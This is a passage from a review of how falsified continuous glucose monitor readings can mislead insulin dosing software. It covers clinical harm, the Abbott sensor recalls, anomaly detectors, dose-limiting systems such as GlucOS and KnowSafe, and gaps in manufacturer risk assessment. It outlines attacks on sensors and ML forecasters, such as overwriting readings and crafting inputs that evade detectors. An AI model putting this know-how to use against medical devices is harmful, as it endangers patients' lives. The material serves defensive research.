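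When the body goes too long without enough insulin, it burns fat for fuel and produces acids called ketones. If these build up, they cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Venugopalan and colleagues write that too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days. A false low therefore leaves more time for someone to notice than a false high does.

Ketoacidosis occurs in clinical trials without any attack. The 2025 meta-analysis *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* counted eight cases among 519 young people, seven of them in the groups using automated insulin. A later review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found that researchers consistently traced such cases to a failed infusion set (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) or to patients not using the system properly,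 and never to the algorithm. An interruption in insulin led to ketoacidosis even though the sensors were presumably working. A false low reading could cause the same interruption and also hide the resulting high glucose.

The alarms fail because they rely on the same false readings. Suppose an attacker adds 60 mg/dL to every reading and the low-glucose alarm is set at 70. The patient's real glucose would have to fall to 10 before the alarm sounded. At a real glucose of 50, the screen would show a safe-looking 110. An app that warns of predicted lows would usually fail too, since its forecast depends mostly on recent readings.

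The alarm's failure to sound may do more harm than the extra insulin. Buckingham and colleagues concluded from their four cases that a sensor can warn of low glucose early enough before a seizure to be useful, although patients can sleep through the alarm. When an attacker falsifies the readings, the patient loses that warning time.

### Grading errors by their effect on treatment

A 60 mg/dL error can be harmless or dangerous depending on the patient's real glucose. RMSE doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the size of the error. Clinical researchers therefore use error grids, which plot each measured or predicted value against the true one and divide the chart into zones based on the treatment that would follow.

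Rubin-Falcone and colleagues checked their forecasts with the oldest widely used grid, which Clarke and colleagues published in 1987. It has five zones:

| True glucose | Forecast | Error | Zone | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 370 | +60 | A | Correct treatment |
| 90 | 150 | +60 | B | Little or no change in treatment |
| 90 | 250 | +160 | C | Insulin for normal glucose |
| 55 | 115 | +60 | D | A low goes untreated |
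| 60 | 200 | +140 | E | Insulin for a low |

The three errors of 60 mg/dL count equally in RMSE but fall in zones A, B and D. The largest error, 160 mg/dL, is in zone C, while an error of 140 is in the worst zone because it would lead to giving insulin to someone who needs sugar.

The second row is the worked example from the start of this section, in which the correction formula led to a final glucose of 50. The grid puts it in a mild zone because Clarke and colleagues assumed that people treat glucose only when it is outside 70 to 180. Software that corrects every reading above 110 violates that assumption. A manufacturer that relied on the grid would need to check that the zones match what its product does.

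Later grids have different boundaries. The Parkes grid also has zones A to E, while the Surveillance grid uses a continuous scale of risk. Namazi and Shakeri compared RMSE with the share of forecasts in Parkes zones C to E, which researchers treat as clinically inaccurate. The two measures sometimes ranked models differently. On 67 patients from one trial, a GRU had the lowest 60-minute RMSE, at 24.1 mg/dL, with 1.31% of its forecasts in the inaccurate zones. Another network, trained with a scoring rule designed for glucose, had the highest RMSE of the seven trained models, at 27.9 mg/dL, but the fewest inaccurate forecasts, at 1.06%, although the difference between the two percentages is within the margin of error.

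Error grids are limited for studying attacks because they grade each reading separately. If every reading is 60 mg/dL too high while the patient's glucose falls from 90 to 50, the errors start in zone B and move to zone D once glucose drops below 70. The grid doesn't show that the early, mild errors caused the later low by prompting extra insulin.

### The Imperial College experiment

Bird and colleagues tested what a false reading does to an insulin dose, using a commercial CGM and a simulated patient. Two pumps mixed glucose solution with a salt solution that imitates the fluid under the skin, and sent the mixture through a small 3D-printed chamber that held the sensor's filament. Every minute, a standard diabetes simulator calculated the simulated patient's glucose, and the pumps adjusted the mixture to match. The sensor's reading went through a phone to OpenAPS, a rule-based insulin controller,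 and the dose it calculated went back into the simulator.

This setup used a real sensor, with its wireless link and delays, without putting anyone at risk. The sensor took about two and a half minutes to respond when the researchers changed the glucose level.

The experiment used one scenario, a virtual adult eating a 60-gram meal. Without the attack, the sensor's mean absolute relative difference (MARD) from the virtual patient's glucose averaged 3.6%. When a phone app replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones, the MARD averaged 18.8% over three runs. OpenAPS recommended more insulin than it had without the attack, with a spike at around 100 minutes. The sensor did not shut down.

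The experiment did not show that the virtual patient's glucose became dangerously low. Bird and colleagues report time below range for an earlier simulation without an attack, but for the attacked runs they report neither that figure nor the lowest glucose. They write that the attack "could result in a life-threatening condition" if nobody detected it. The false readings did change the dose, which directly supports the third premise for this controller, but the experiment did not test the fourth premise.

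The MARD result also shows that an average can obscure an attack. The sensor under attack still met the 20% criterion the researchers cite for acceptable performance, presumably in part because the average included readings from outside the attack and from moments when the attack lapsed.

One virtual adult can't represent the range of real patients, and the simulation didn't include a patient's ability to feel symptoms, question a dose or do a finger-stick test. It also had no machine-learning model, so its results can't show whether a forecast would have made the overdose larger or smaller.

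### Two faults in commercial sensors

Faulty sensors have already given false readings to large numbers of people. On 24 November, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. The fault came from one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the US. Abbott estimated that half of those had already expired or been used. Users had reported incorrect low readings, according to Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, and the company's tests confirmed the problem.

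Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide (57 in the US) and seven deaths (none in the US). It described these as "potentially associated with this issue". The FDA's early alert gave the same totals but left out "potentially". The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Some of the increase may come from people who reported older injuries after hearing about the recall. Neither Abbott nor the FDA says the false readings caused all these injuries and deaths.

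If about 1.5 million of the US sensors had been used or had expired, the 57 reported events amount to about one for every 26,000 sensors. The risk from a sensor that gave falsely low readings could be much higher, because many of those sensors probably worked properly and many injuries may have gone unreported.

A lawsuit describes how one such death might have happened. According to McCune Law Group, which represents the claimant, Michael Ford's sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his glucose was 551. He ate sugar to treat the apparent low and died after cardiac arrests on 17 November 2025. These are allegations, and no account published so far reports a court ruling on them. The Croatian newspaper Večernji list's *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*, which follows NBC News reporting, lists Ford among the dead. He can't be one of the seven in the first count, because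 it ended three days before he died and included no US deaths.

In another case in the same article, a 71-year-old woman went to emergency care several times because her sensor warned of dangerously low glucose. At the hospital, finger-stick tests, which can also be done at home, showed that her glucose was normal.

In July 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, the same direction of error as in the attack. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths, and warns of seizures, coma, brain damage and death. The FDA's enforcement record describes the same two dangers as the arithmetic: users may calculate larger correction doses, and they may miss low glucose because the sensor shows a normal or high reading.

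The two recalls are the best evidence that real patients act on false readings. Patients have good reason to do so, because the FDA describes these sensors as intended to replace finger-stick tests for most treatment decisions. An attack would carry a different risk from a manufacturing fault. An attacker could choose whom to target and when, and could make the false values look believable, but would probably reach far fewer people than a fault in a production line that made 3 million sensors.

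### What can interrupt the harm

Many apps that recommend insulin require the patient to approve the dose. This step helps catch a false reading only if the patient has information the app lacks. A false reading of 150 mg/dL with a suggested dose of 0.8 units looks like an ordinary correction. A reading of 300 mg/dL several hours after the last meal is easier to doubt, so patients may be most likely to question the largest overdoses.

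Automated systems give patients fewer chances to question a false reading. It would be unfair to call them careless for trusting these systems. Bird and colleagues point out that the systems are meant to need as little attention as possible and that the devices have gone through medical testing.

Symptoms can reveal a falsely high reading. Someone who feels shaky while the app shows 150 has good reason to check, and both Abbott and the FDA tell users to do a finger-stick test when a reading doesn't match how they feel. An attacker who controls only the CGM can't change the result of that test. But the advice only helps if the patient notices something wrong, and many episodes of low blood sugar cause no symptoms.

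Routine finger-stick tests can miss most episodes of low glucose, so they don't reliably reveal a false sensor reading. *High number of hypoglycaemic episodes identified by CGM among home-dwelling older people* reports on 56 people aged 65 or over who received care at home in Norway and wore continuous glucose monitors (CGMs). The CGMs recorded 37 lows, some lasting more than six hours, and routine blood tests found only four of them. The people doing the tests might have tested more often if they had suspected a sensor error.

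People respond well to accurate warnings. Venugopalan and colleagues gave six students with type 1 diabetes, who already had standard CGM alarms, an extra alert that projected the trend of the last 20 minutes of readings forward to warn of a low 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, their average time in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The group was very small, but the result supports the researchers' description of people as the last line of defence, provided the sensor is accurate. A false high reading would stop both the extra alert and the standard low-glucose alarms from sounding.

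### Who has the least protection

People with type 1 diabetes who have had many lows can stop feeling them, a condition called impaired awareness. In *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes*, eight people with this condition had 35 lows during four days of monitoring, and 27 of the lows (77%) caused no symptoms. These patients depend on their sensors more than most, so a falsely high reading during a low would remove their main warning.

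Older people may be in a similar position. *Feasibility of continuous glucose monitoring in an acute geriatric unit* recorded 61 lows among 52 hospital patients, and none caused symptoms. CGM alarms were active for everyone, so staff may have treated some lows before symptoms developed. An older person living alone might have nobody to treat a low.

Sleep weakens several protections against low glucose. The body's hormone response is smaller, and people with type 1 diabetes are less likely to wake than people without it, according to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*. In the study of people with impaired awareness, lows lasted an average of 82 minutes at night and 46 during the day. A sleeping patient can't approve a dose, which protects them from an app that only gives advice, but not from a pump that acts on its own or a dose they approved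 just before going to bed.

Children often depend on a parent or carer to notice a low. In the studies the same review cites, patients, families and carers missed almost half of the lows at night. Many parents follow their child's readings on their own phone, but if the readings are already false when they leave the child's phone, the parent sees the same reassuring number. A young child asleep on an automated pump may then be protected only by a parent who gets up to do a finger-stick test, or by a limit on how much insulin the pump can give.

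## Detecting false readings and limiting the dose

Developers can protect patients by making readings hard to forge, checking for false readings before a model uses them, and limiting how much insulin the pump can deliver in response to a wrong forecast. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on stored records or simulated patients, often with an attacker who doesn't try to evade them.

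### Proving where a reading came from

Authentication matters more than encryption against false readings. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone changed it. In a typical scheme, the sensor and the app share a secret key. The sensor uses the key, the reading and a message number to calculate a short code called a tag, which it sends with the reading. The app repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Someone who changes 90 mg/dL to 250 on the way can't produce the right tag without the key. The message number lets the app reject a genuine message that an attacker recorded after dinner and sent again at night.

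Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many CGMs send glucose values over Bluetooth unencrypted. Bluetooth's own security may not be enough, because BLURtooth, the weakness they assumed in their attack, lies in how Bluetooth derives its keys. A separate key in the sensor and app software would still protect the readings if the Bluetooth key were compromised.

Authentication between sensor and app stops some attacks and leaves others untouched:

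| Source of the false reading | Does authentication stop it? |
|---|---|
| Message forged or altered on the radio link | Yes |
| Old message sent again | Yes, if messages carry a number or time |
| Value overwritten on the sensor | No |
| Value altered on the phone after the app has checked it | No |
| Value altered on a company's server | No |
| Faulty sensor | No |
| Manipulated food | No, because the reading is true |

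The sensor also has to check the identity of any device that tries to change its data. Otherwise, an attacker could overwrite values on the sensor, as in the Imperial College test.

A pump or server could check the sensor's original tag itself, so that malicious software on the phone could block a reading but not alter it unnoticed. This is harder when different companies make the sensor and the dosing software, because the software company needs a way to verify the sensor company's tags. The check also doesn't help if the phone calculates the dose.

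### How anomaly detectors work

An anomaly detector examines the reading itself, so it could in principle catch a false value whatever its source. In the system that Elnawawy and colleagues described in 2025, a detector on the server checks each glucose reading before the forecasting model uses it. They tested three types:

- **Nearest neighbours** compares new data with the seven most similar examples in its training data and gives it the label that most of them have.
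- **A one-class support vector machine** draws a boundary around its training data and flags anything outside.
- **MAD-GAN** uses two LSTMs, one that generates imitation patient records and one that learns to distinguish them from real records. It scores each hour of new data by how poorly the first network can reproduce it and how unusual it looks to the second.

All three work best when false readings look different from real ones, but people with diabetes often really do have high glucose. A false reading of 250 mg/dL stands out in the records of someone who rarely goes above 180, but not in those of someone who reaches 250 most evenings.

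Elnawawy and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a nearest-neighbours detector on all 12 people in OhioT1DM. The detector missed a much larger share of the false readings for the person with the lowest ratio of normal to abnormal glucose than for the person with the highest. The attack on the forecasting model also succeeded more often against the person with the lowest ratio.

Standard statistical tests for outliers have a similar problem. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues applied one to the patients' genuine data:

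score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a value from the median. The test counts a value as an outlier if its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. Across all the recorded variables, it marked 11.9% of a person's data as outliers on average, and 19.3% at most. A second common test marked an average of 3.2%. Nobody had attacked these records, so a detector based on either test would have raised many false alarms.

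### Choosing whose records to train on

The 2025 study by Elnawawy and colleagues proposed training detectors only on the people who were hardest to attack. Their glucose tends to be normal, so a detector trained on their records should find false highs more unusual. The researchers identified these people with the risk score described earlier, which multiplies a severity weight by the square of the change in the forecast. If an attack raises a forecast from 90 to 210 mg/dL, the patient moves from normal to high, which has a weight of 32:

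risk = 32 × (210 − 90)² = 32 × 14,400 = 460,800

The weight is 64 if the attack turns a low forecast into a high one and 16 if it turns a low one into a normal one. False decreases have weights of 8, 4 or 2. Because the formula squares the change, the size of an error can easily affect the score more than its type does. Raising a fasting patient's forecast from 65 to 130 mg/dL scores 64 × 65², or 270,400. That is well below the score in the first example, although this patient is already low and needs sugar. The researchers chose the weights without clinicians and listed that choice as a limitation of the study.

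They then compared detectors trained on the three less vulnerable people with detectors trained on all 12:

| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Up 27.5% | Down 5% |
| One-class support vector machine | Up 16.8% | Up 7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | None (already 100%) | Little or none |

Detectors trained on the three less vulnerable people had higher recall than detectors trained on three people chosen at random, averaged over ten draws, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data. These detectors also did about as well on the more vulnerable people, whose records they had not trained on, as on the less vulnerable.

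The percentages are relative, so a 27.5% rise would take recall from 60% to 76.5%, not to 87.5%. The paper shows the underlying values only in charts, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It reports that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose 7.3% for nearest neighbours:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the three changes to be consistent, recall must have started at about 1.2 times precision. Recall rose 27.5% and can't exceed 100%, so it started at 78% or less, which puts the starting precision at 64% or less. Precision after the change was then at most about 61%, so roughly four in ten alarms, or more, were false. This is only an estimate, because averages across patients don't always follow this arithmetic exactly.

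MAD-GAN's perfect recall also means little without the number of false alarms, because a detector that flagged every reading would have perfect recall too.

Another drawback is that a detector that learns what is normal from people who rarely have high glucose may flag genuine highs in people who often have them. Elnawawy and colleagues later gave this as the likely reason for the drop in precision with nearest neighbours. The people affected are also the ones who most often need correction doses.

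### What ROAST added

In *ROAST*, the 2026 successor, Elnawawy and colleagues also added false readings from the less vulnerable people to the training data, to keep the detectors from learning too narrow a definition of normal and raising more false alarms. They tested this on models that predict glucose levels, sepsis and deaths in hospital.

They also changed the risk score. It now squares the change in the glucose reading, rather than the change in the forecast, and multiplies the result by a single number taken from a regression model. Errors of the same size therefore get the same score whether the patient's glucose was low, normal or high. This removes the arbitrary weights, but the score no longer accounts for clinical danger.

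ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% in the black-box tests. Much of this came from one result, a gain of 89.8% for the one-class support vector machine on the hospital deaths data. If the average covers all nine combinations of detector and dataset, the other eight gained about 7% on average.

For glucose, the nearest-neighbours method's recall rose 27.8% and its precision fell 4.97%, while the one-class support vector machine's precision rose 7.46%. These figures are almost the same as in 2025, so the added false readings seem to have made little difference to the glucose results.

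The gains were smaller in a white-box test on glucose, where the attacker used the fast gradient sign method. Recall rose 9.90% for nearest neighbours and 1.88% for the one-class support vector machine, though the second gain could easily be due to chance. The paper's overall white-box gain of 3.93% matches the average of these two gains and a gain of zero for MAD-GAN, so it appears to come from the glucose data alone.

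For the more vulnerable patients, recall rose from 65% to 71%, averaged over all the datasets, attacks and detectors, so the detectors still missed 29% of the false data. An attacker usually has to falsify several readings in a row, which gives a detector several chances to catch the attack. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing six false readings in a row would be about 1 in 1,700. But successive glucose readings are similar, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the next.

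The detectors may also raise many false alarms. For nearest neighbours and the one-class support vector machine, the researchers chose settings that can treat up to half of the training data as abnormal. If those data are all genuine, the detectors could flag up to half of a patient's ordinary readings, or 144 a day. A manufacturer would need settings that flag fewer readings, which would lower recall.

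ROAST cut the time needed to train a detector. On the glucose data, training the one-class support vector machine took 28 seconds instead of 472. But the researchers first had to simulate the attack to find out which people were less vulnerable, which took about 25 minutes per person, or five hours for all 12.

The main limit on these results is that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The attacker chooses readings only to mislead the forecasting model and doesn't try to make them look normal. An attacker with a copy of the detector could search for readings that raise the forecast without setting off an alarm. Kashyap and colleagues did something similar when they looked for wrong insulin doses just under an alarm limit. Recall in both studies would therefore probably be lower against an attacker who prepares for the detector.

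ROAST's design lets the sensor repeat a measurement that the detector has flagged. Repeating it would help with a brief sensor error, but an attacker who controls the link could falsify the repeat too. A finger-stick test would be a better check.

### When attackers target the detector

Neural detectors can be fooled by deliberately altered inputs. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues showed this for monitors that label insulin commands safe or unsafe, and made them harder to fool by training the networks on written safety rules. But this training lowered the LSTM monitor's F1 score on unaltered data from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulated insulin system and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other.

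The written rules alone were inadequate in the second system, where the rule-based monitor was only 61% accurate, compared with 99% for the LSTM.

The study measured robustness mainly by the share of labels that an attack changed, in either direction. The direction matters to patients because an attack that makes an unsafe command look safe lets an overdose through, while one that makes a safe command look unsafe causes the patient to miss insulin they need.

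In *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection* (2022), Levy-Loboda and colleagues used machine learning and patterns over time to look for manipulated insulin doses. These patterns describe how long states last and how they overlap, such as high active insulin while glucose is falling. The approach suits attacks that change the dose directly, because the dose no longer fits the glucose record. It may work less well against false glucose readings, because the dose can fit the false reading, as a correction dose of 2.8 units does for a false reading of 250 mg/dL.

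Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026), in *DSTAN-Med*, trained a detector on four kinds of false medical data: sudden spikes, frozen values, gradual drifts and constant offsets. Their network checks separately for changes over time and for disagreements between sensors. It detected 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more attacks than the best earlier method of its type.

The data came from intensive care monitors and wearable sensors and did not include glucose, although one passage in the paper describes industrial and water-system data instead. The detector could compare six channels in each dataset, such as heart rate and blood pressure, but a diabetes app often has only one automatic source of glucose data.

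Hasan and colleagues also added a filter that cancels alarms when the readings are within established limits for the body. In their tests, this raised precision by 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points and reduced sensitivity very little. The same filter could be dangerous if applied to glucose, because a false reading of 250 mg/dL is within the range a body can produce, so the filter might cancel a correct alarm.

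### Limiting how far a model can move the dose

A limit on the dose can protect the patient even if nobody detects the attack. Venugopalan and colleagues designed GlucOS around the idea that all correct dosing methods give the same amount of insulin over a long enough period. A good predictive model gives it at better times, for example by starting before a meal has raised glucose. GlucOS lets a neural network give insulin early but limits how much.

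Every five minutes, the neural network and a simple controller each calculate an insulin rate. The controller responds only to current measurements, while the network can anticipate a meal. GlucOS adds up how much more insulin the network has given over the past three hours than the controller would have. It allows this excess to reach three hours' worth of background insulin, then reduces the network's commands to stay within that limit.

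For someone who needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, the limit would be 2.4 units. If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the glucose the body keeps producing should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose could still fall too low in the meantime.

They tested the limit on the 21 virtual patients described earlier, with both normal and tenfold doses:

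| Method | Average time between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Simple controller only | 82.48% |
| Neural network, no limit | 88.44% |
| Neural network with the limit | 86.84% |
| Tenfold doses, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold doses with the limit | 78.22% |

The limit prevented most of the harm and worsened glucose control only slightly when the network worked properly. The effect was larger for adolescents, whose time in range fell from 85.23% to 82.38%, barely better than the 81.98% they got from the simple controller. For the tenfold doses, the paper gives time in range but not time in hypoglycaemia, so it is unclear whether the limit met the researchers' goal of less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL.

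One person with type 1 diabetes has also used the full GlucOS system to control his own insulin. During the week the researchers report, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never low. GlucOS used the simple controller's command instead of the network's 27.1% of the time, so the limit affected many ordinary decisions. A week of data from one person can't show how well the system would work for others.

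GlucOS also checks the commands that reach the pump. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, it detected every command that the researchers added, dropped or changed. When it finds a mismatch, it blocks further commands and hands control to the user.

None of this protects the patient from false CGM readings, which GlucOS treats as correct. Suppose every reading is 60 mg/dL too high, and the simple controller responds like the correction formula with a factor of 50. The controller would give 1.2 extra units, and the network could then add up to another 2.4.

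Another check in GlucOS compares the change in glucose with the change expected from recent insulin. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the system stops insulin, and after two hours it alerts the user and switches to manual control. This could catch an unexpected drop during exercise, but a constant offset would not trigger it. If every reading is 60 mg/dL too high, a fall from 90 to 70 appears as a fall from 150 to 130, which is the same 20 mg/dL change.

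A fixed maximum dose avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on glucose. If the maximum is 1 unit over four hours, a false reading can't cause an automatic correction of more than 1 unit in that time. But someone whose glucose really is 250 mg/dL would get only 1 of the 2.8 units they need. The limit has to cover a period and not just a single dose, or an attacker could trigger several small corrections.

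### Predicting harm and correcting the command

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, proposed software that replaces a dangerous insulin command with a safer one. It sits between the controller and the part of the pump that delivers insulin, and works in four steps:

1. One LSTM predicts the next 30 minutes. If it finds no danger, another predicts the next two hours.
2. If predicted glucose goes below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, the software calculates how much time is left.
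3. A path-planning method from robotics finds a gradual route back to the target range.
4. Another network turns that route into insulin commands.

The researchers trained the networks to follow medical rules as well as data, such as the rule to stop insulin when glucose is very low. They tested the software on 20 virtual patients with two insulin controllers. In some simulations they raised the glucose value inside the controller by 32 or 64 mg/dL, and in others they froze the value or changed the insulin rate.

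Without protection, glucose went too high or too low in 6,545 of the simulations. KnowSafe prevented this in 92.8% of them, compared with 50.9% for written rules alone and 52.7% for neural networks trained without the rules. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 44 simulations and never below 54.

Those results depend on the favourable assumption that KnowSafe receives the true sensor reading. The attacker changed the glucose value only inside the controller, so KnowSafe could detect that the controller was giving insulin to someone who didn't need it. If the sensor reading itself is false, KnowSafe has no true value to work from.

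Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test of that situation, using a detector that adds up unexplained differences between the readings and a model's predictions:

new total = old total + size of difference − allowance

The total can't go below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With illustrative values of 5 mg/dL for the allowance and 30 for the threshold, a single reading 60 too high would set off the alarm. Readings that each differ by 10 would set it off after 35 minutes, and readings that each differ by 4 never would.

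After an alarm, KnowSafe stopped using the suspect readings and estimated glucose from earlier, trusted data. Its success rate fell slightly, from 92.8% to 88.7%, but the share of simulations with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. That increase matters because low glucose is the main danger from a falsely high reading.

The researchers also tried attacks meant to avoid detection. Large changes triggered an alarm within a few readings, and small constant changes didn't alter the insulin dose enough to cause harm. This is the most encouraging evidence that a detector and a dose limit could work together against false readings.

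Real patients would be harder to protect than simulated ones. The simulations covered 12.5 hours without meals or exercise. The typical error of the 30-minute model was 0.38 and 2.85 mg/dL in the two simulators, while the prediction error on two sets of real patients' records was 6.35 and 7.69 mg/dL. A detector for real patients would have to tolerate larger errors to avoid constant alarms, which would let an attacker change readings by more without being detected.

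A slow drift might be especially hard to detect. If an attacker adds another 3 mg/dL at each reading, the error reaches 60 mg/dL after 100 minutes. But if the detector bases each prediction on the previous false reading, the new reading differs from the prediction by only about 3 mg/dL, which is below the allowance in the example. A detector that compared readings with an older trusted value or a finger-stick test would have a better chance of catching the drift.

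### False alarms and withheld insulin

Precision in these studies is a poor guide to what share of alarms would be real in everyday use, because the researchers put many attacks into the test data. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false readings and 10% of genuine ones. If half of the test readings are false, its precision is 90%.

Suppose a patient wears a CGM for a year and someone attacks it once, for two hours. The sensor takes about 105,000 readings, of which 24 are false. The detector flags about 22 of the false readings, but also about 10,500 genuine ones. Only one alarm in 490 is real, and the patient gets 29 false alarms a day.

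Even if the detector flagged 0.1% of genuine readings, it would raise about 105 false alarms in the year. There is also no reason to expect anywhere near one attack per patient per year, and at a more realistic rate almost every alarm would be false.

Software could wait for several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm. This would prevent alarms from isolated sensor errors, but a genuine high after a meal can last for hours and could still set off the alarm. Waiting also gives a false reading more time to prompt a dose.

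Elnawawy and colleagues argued in 2025 that catching attacks matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a missed attack can kill while a false alarm mainly makes the system less available. Whether they are right depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Asking for a finger-stick test is a nuisance, but stopping insulin every time would be much worse, particularly for someone whose glucose is often high.

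Venugopalan and colleagues warn that stopping insulin can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is still active. Repeated interruptions could eventually lead to ketoacidosis. An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. Hasan and colleagues consider attackers who want to wear down users' trust until they ignore warnings.

The two dose-limiting systems also intervened when there was no attack. Over 90 days, the GlucOS check on glucose changes found a mismatch 9.0% of the time in the person using the full system. Forty-nine mismatches lasted at least 30 minutes, and the longest lasted 65 minutes. He and the researchers reviewed the five of these longer mismatches from the most recent week and traced them all to exercise, when reducing insulin often makes sense anyway.

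KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of the 11,095 simulated nights that would have been safe without it. None of those interventions pushed glucose out of range. A simpler neural method intervened in 96.9% of the safe nights and created a new danger in 21.3%, so a badly designed defence can itself harm patients.

When a high reading looks suspicious, the app could sensibly continue the usual background insulin, hold back any automatic correction and alert the patient to do a finger-stick test. If the app shows 250 mg/dL but glucose is really 90, this prevents a 2.8-unit overdose. If glucose really is 250, it delays a needed correction until the patient does the test. A patient who sleeps through the alert would spend longer with high glucose but would still get background insulin.

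## How manufacturers and regulators assess the risk

A manufacturer is likely to build these defences only if its risk assessment shows that false readings could reach its product and cause harm. Many assessments cover one device at a time, so they can miss a danger that several devices create together. US and European rules cover parts of this problem, but none of the main ones specifies testing an insulin product with believable false readings.

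### How separate assessments can miss a shared danger

Suppose a patient's sensor, app and pump come from three different companies. The sensor company finds that a nearby phone can overwrite readings, but rates the flaw as moderate because its product delivers no insulin. The app company confirms that its app recommends the right dose for each reading, and the pump company confirms that its pump delivers the dose it receives. All three products pass, but an attacker who changes a reading from 90 to 150 mg/dL could still cause the 0.8-unit overdose described earlier.

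In cars and factories, one company usually designs the device and its software together. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, point out that patients or clinics, who rarely have security training, often do the final assembly of a medical system. The number of possible systems also grows quickly. An app that works with nine sensors, five pumps and two kinds of phone has 90 combinations, each with its own weaknesses.

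Elnawawy and colleagues found a gap in the risk assessment of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. Its makers had assessed the software for a range of security risks, but not the camera that takes the photographs, which came with a computer running Windows 7, an old system with known flaws.

### The 2024 survey of 20 devices

That case comes from the survey that Elnawawy and colleagues published alongside their attack. The FDA had authorised 521 machine-learning devices by the end of 2022, too many to examine by hand, so the researchers chose 20. The sample covered 13 of the FDA's 15 medical specialties, leaving out dentistry and haematology for lack of information. Half of the devices were software for a user's own phone or computer, and the rest came with their own hardware. Some were for use in hospitals and others at home.

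Three of the 20 manage diabetes. The table includes the type of algorithm each product uses, according to this survey and to a follow-up by much of the same group, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*:

| Product | Worst result of a wrong prediction | Security assessment on public record | Algorithm, 2024 paper | Algorithm, 2025 paper |
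|---|---|---|---|---|
| WellDoc BlueStar | Wrong diagnosis | Followed FDA guidance | Convolutional network | Decision trees (a guess) |
| d-Nav | Fatal wrong treatment | Followed FDA guidance | LSTM and a simpler network | Reinforcement learning |
| One Drop | Fatal wrong treatment | None | Simple neural network | LSTM (a guess) |

The researchers changed their answer for all three products within about a year, which shows how little outsiders can learn from public records. The change also weakens the argument that the model attacked in 2024 resembles d-Nav.

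The survey found that over 80% of manufacturers either gave no information about a security assessment or used inadequate methods. Another 5% used proprietary methods, and 12% used existing techniques that the researchers also consider insufficient. These percentages cannot describe the 20 devices, since 12% of 20 is 2.4, and the paper does not identify the group they do describe. The paper lists no assessment for 11 of the 20 devices, or 55%.

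The researchers relied on manufacturers' websites and the FDA's published summaries. Manufacturers also give the FDA confidential documents, so someone may have assessed security even if the summary doesn't mention it. The finding is better evidence of what patients and other companies can learn than of what manufacturers do.

Mitra and colleagues put the figure at over 65% in April 2025. They found no summary that mentioned a security assessment until 2014, the year the FDA issued guidance on the subject. Recent summaries mention these assessments more often, but manufacturers may be doing more of them or just reporting more of them.

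### Four common methods applied to one glucose meter

Elnawawy and colleagues criticise four methods in particular:

- **STRIDE** is a Microsoft checklist that sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.
- **DREAD**, also from Microsoft, rates a threat by its damage, how reliably an attacker can repeat it, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover.
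- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** lists the ways each part of a system could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure.
- **The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)** rates the severity of software flaws and produces the scores in CISA's advisories.

Take a Bluetooth glucose meter with a flaw that lets an attacker add 60 mg/dL to every reading:

| Method | What it captures | What it can miss |
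|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Someone can tamper with the reading | How they do it, and what the false reading does to the dose |
| DREAD | The attack is easy or hard, and affects few or many users | How the meter's flaw endangers the rest of the system |
| FMEA | The meter can read too high | How the error spreads through the model, and that an attacker can choose its timing |
| CVSS | The flaw lets an attacker change data | That the data sets an insulin dose |

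Some of the criticism faults these methods for not doing things they weren't designed to do. STRIDE helps people find threats, so it makes little sense to fault it for not ranking them. FMEA came from the study of breakdowns, which, unlike attacks, aren't deliberately timed. Elnawawy and colleagues themselves acknowledge that CVSS is not a risk assessment model. Manufacturers can also combine methods, such as by using STRIDE to find a threat and CVSS to rate the flaw behind it.

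Other criticisms are overstated. An assessor using DREAD can give a higher damage rating to an attacker who changes data than to one who reads it, although the researchers write that DREAD cannot distinguish the two. They also object that CVSS rates a loss of service the same in an insulin system as in an ordinary website. That is true of its base score, but an assessor can use the CVSS environmental score to adjust the rating for where the product is used.

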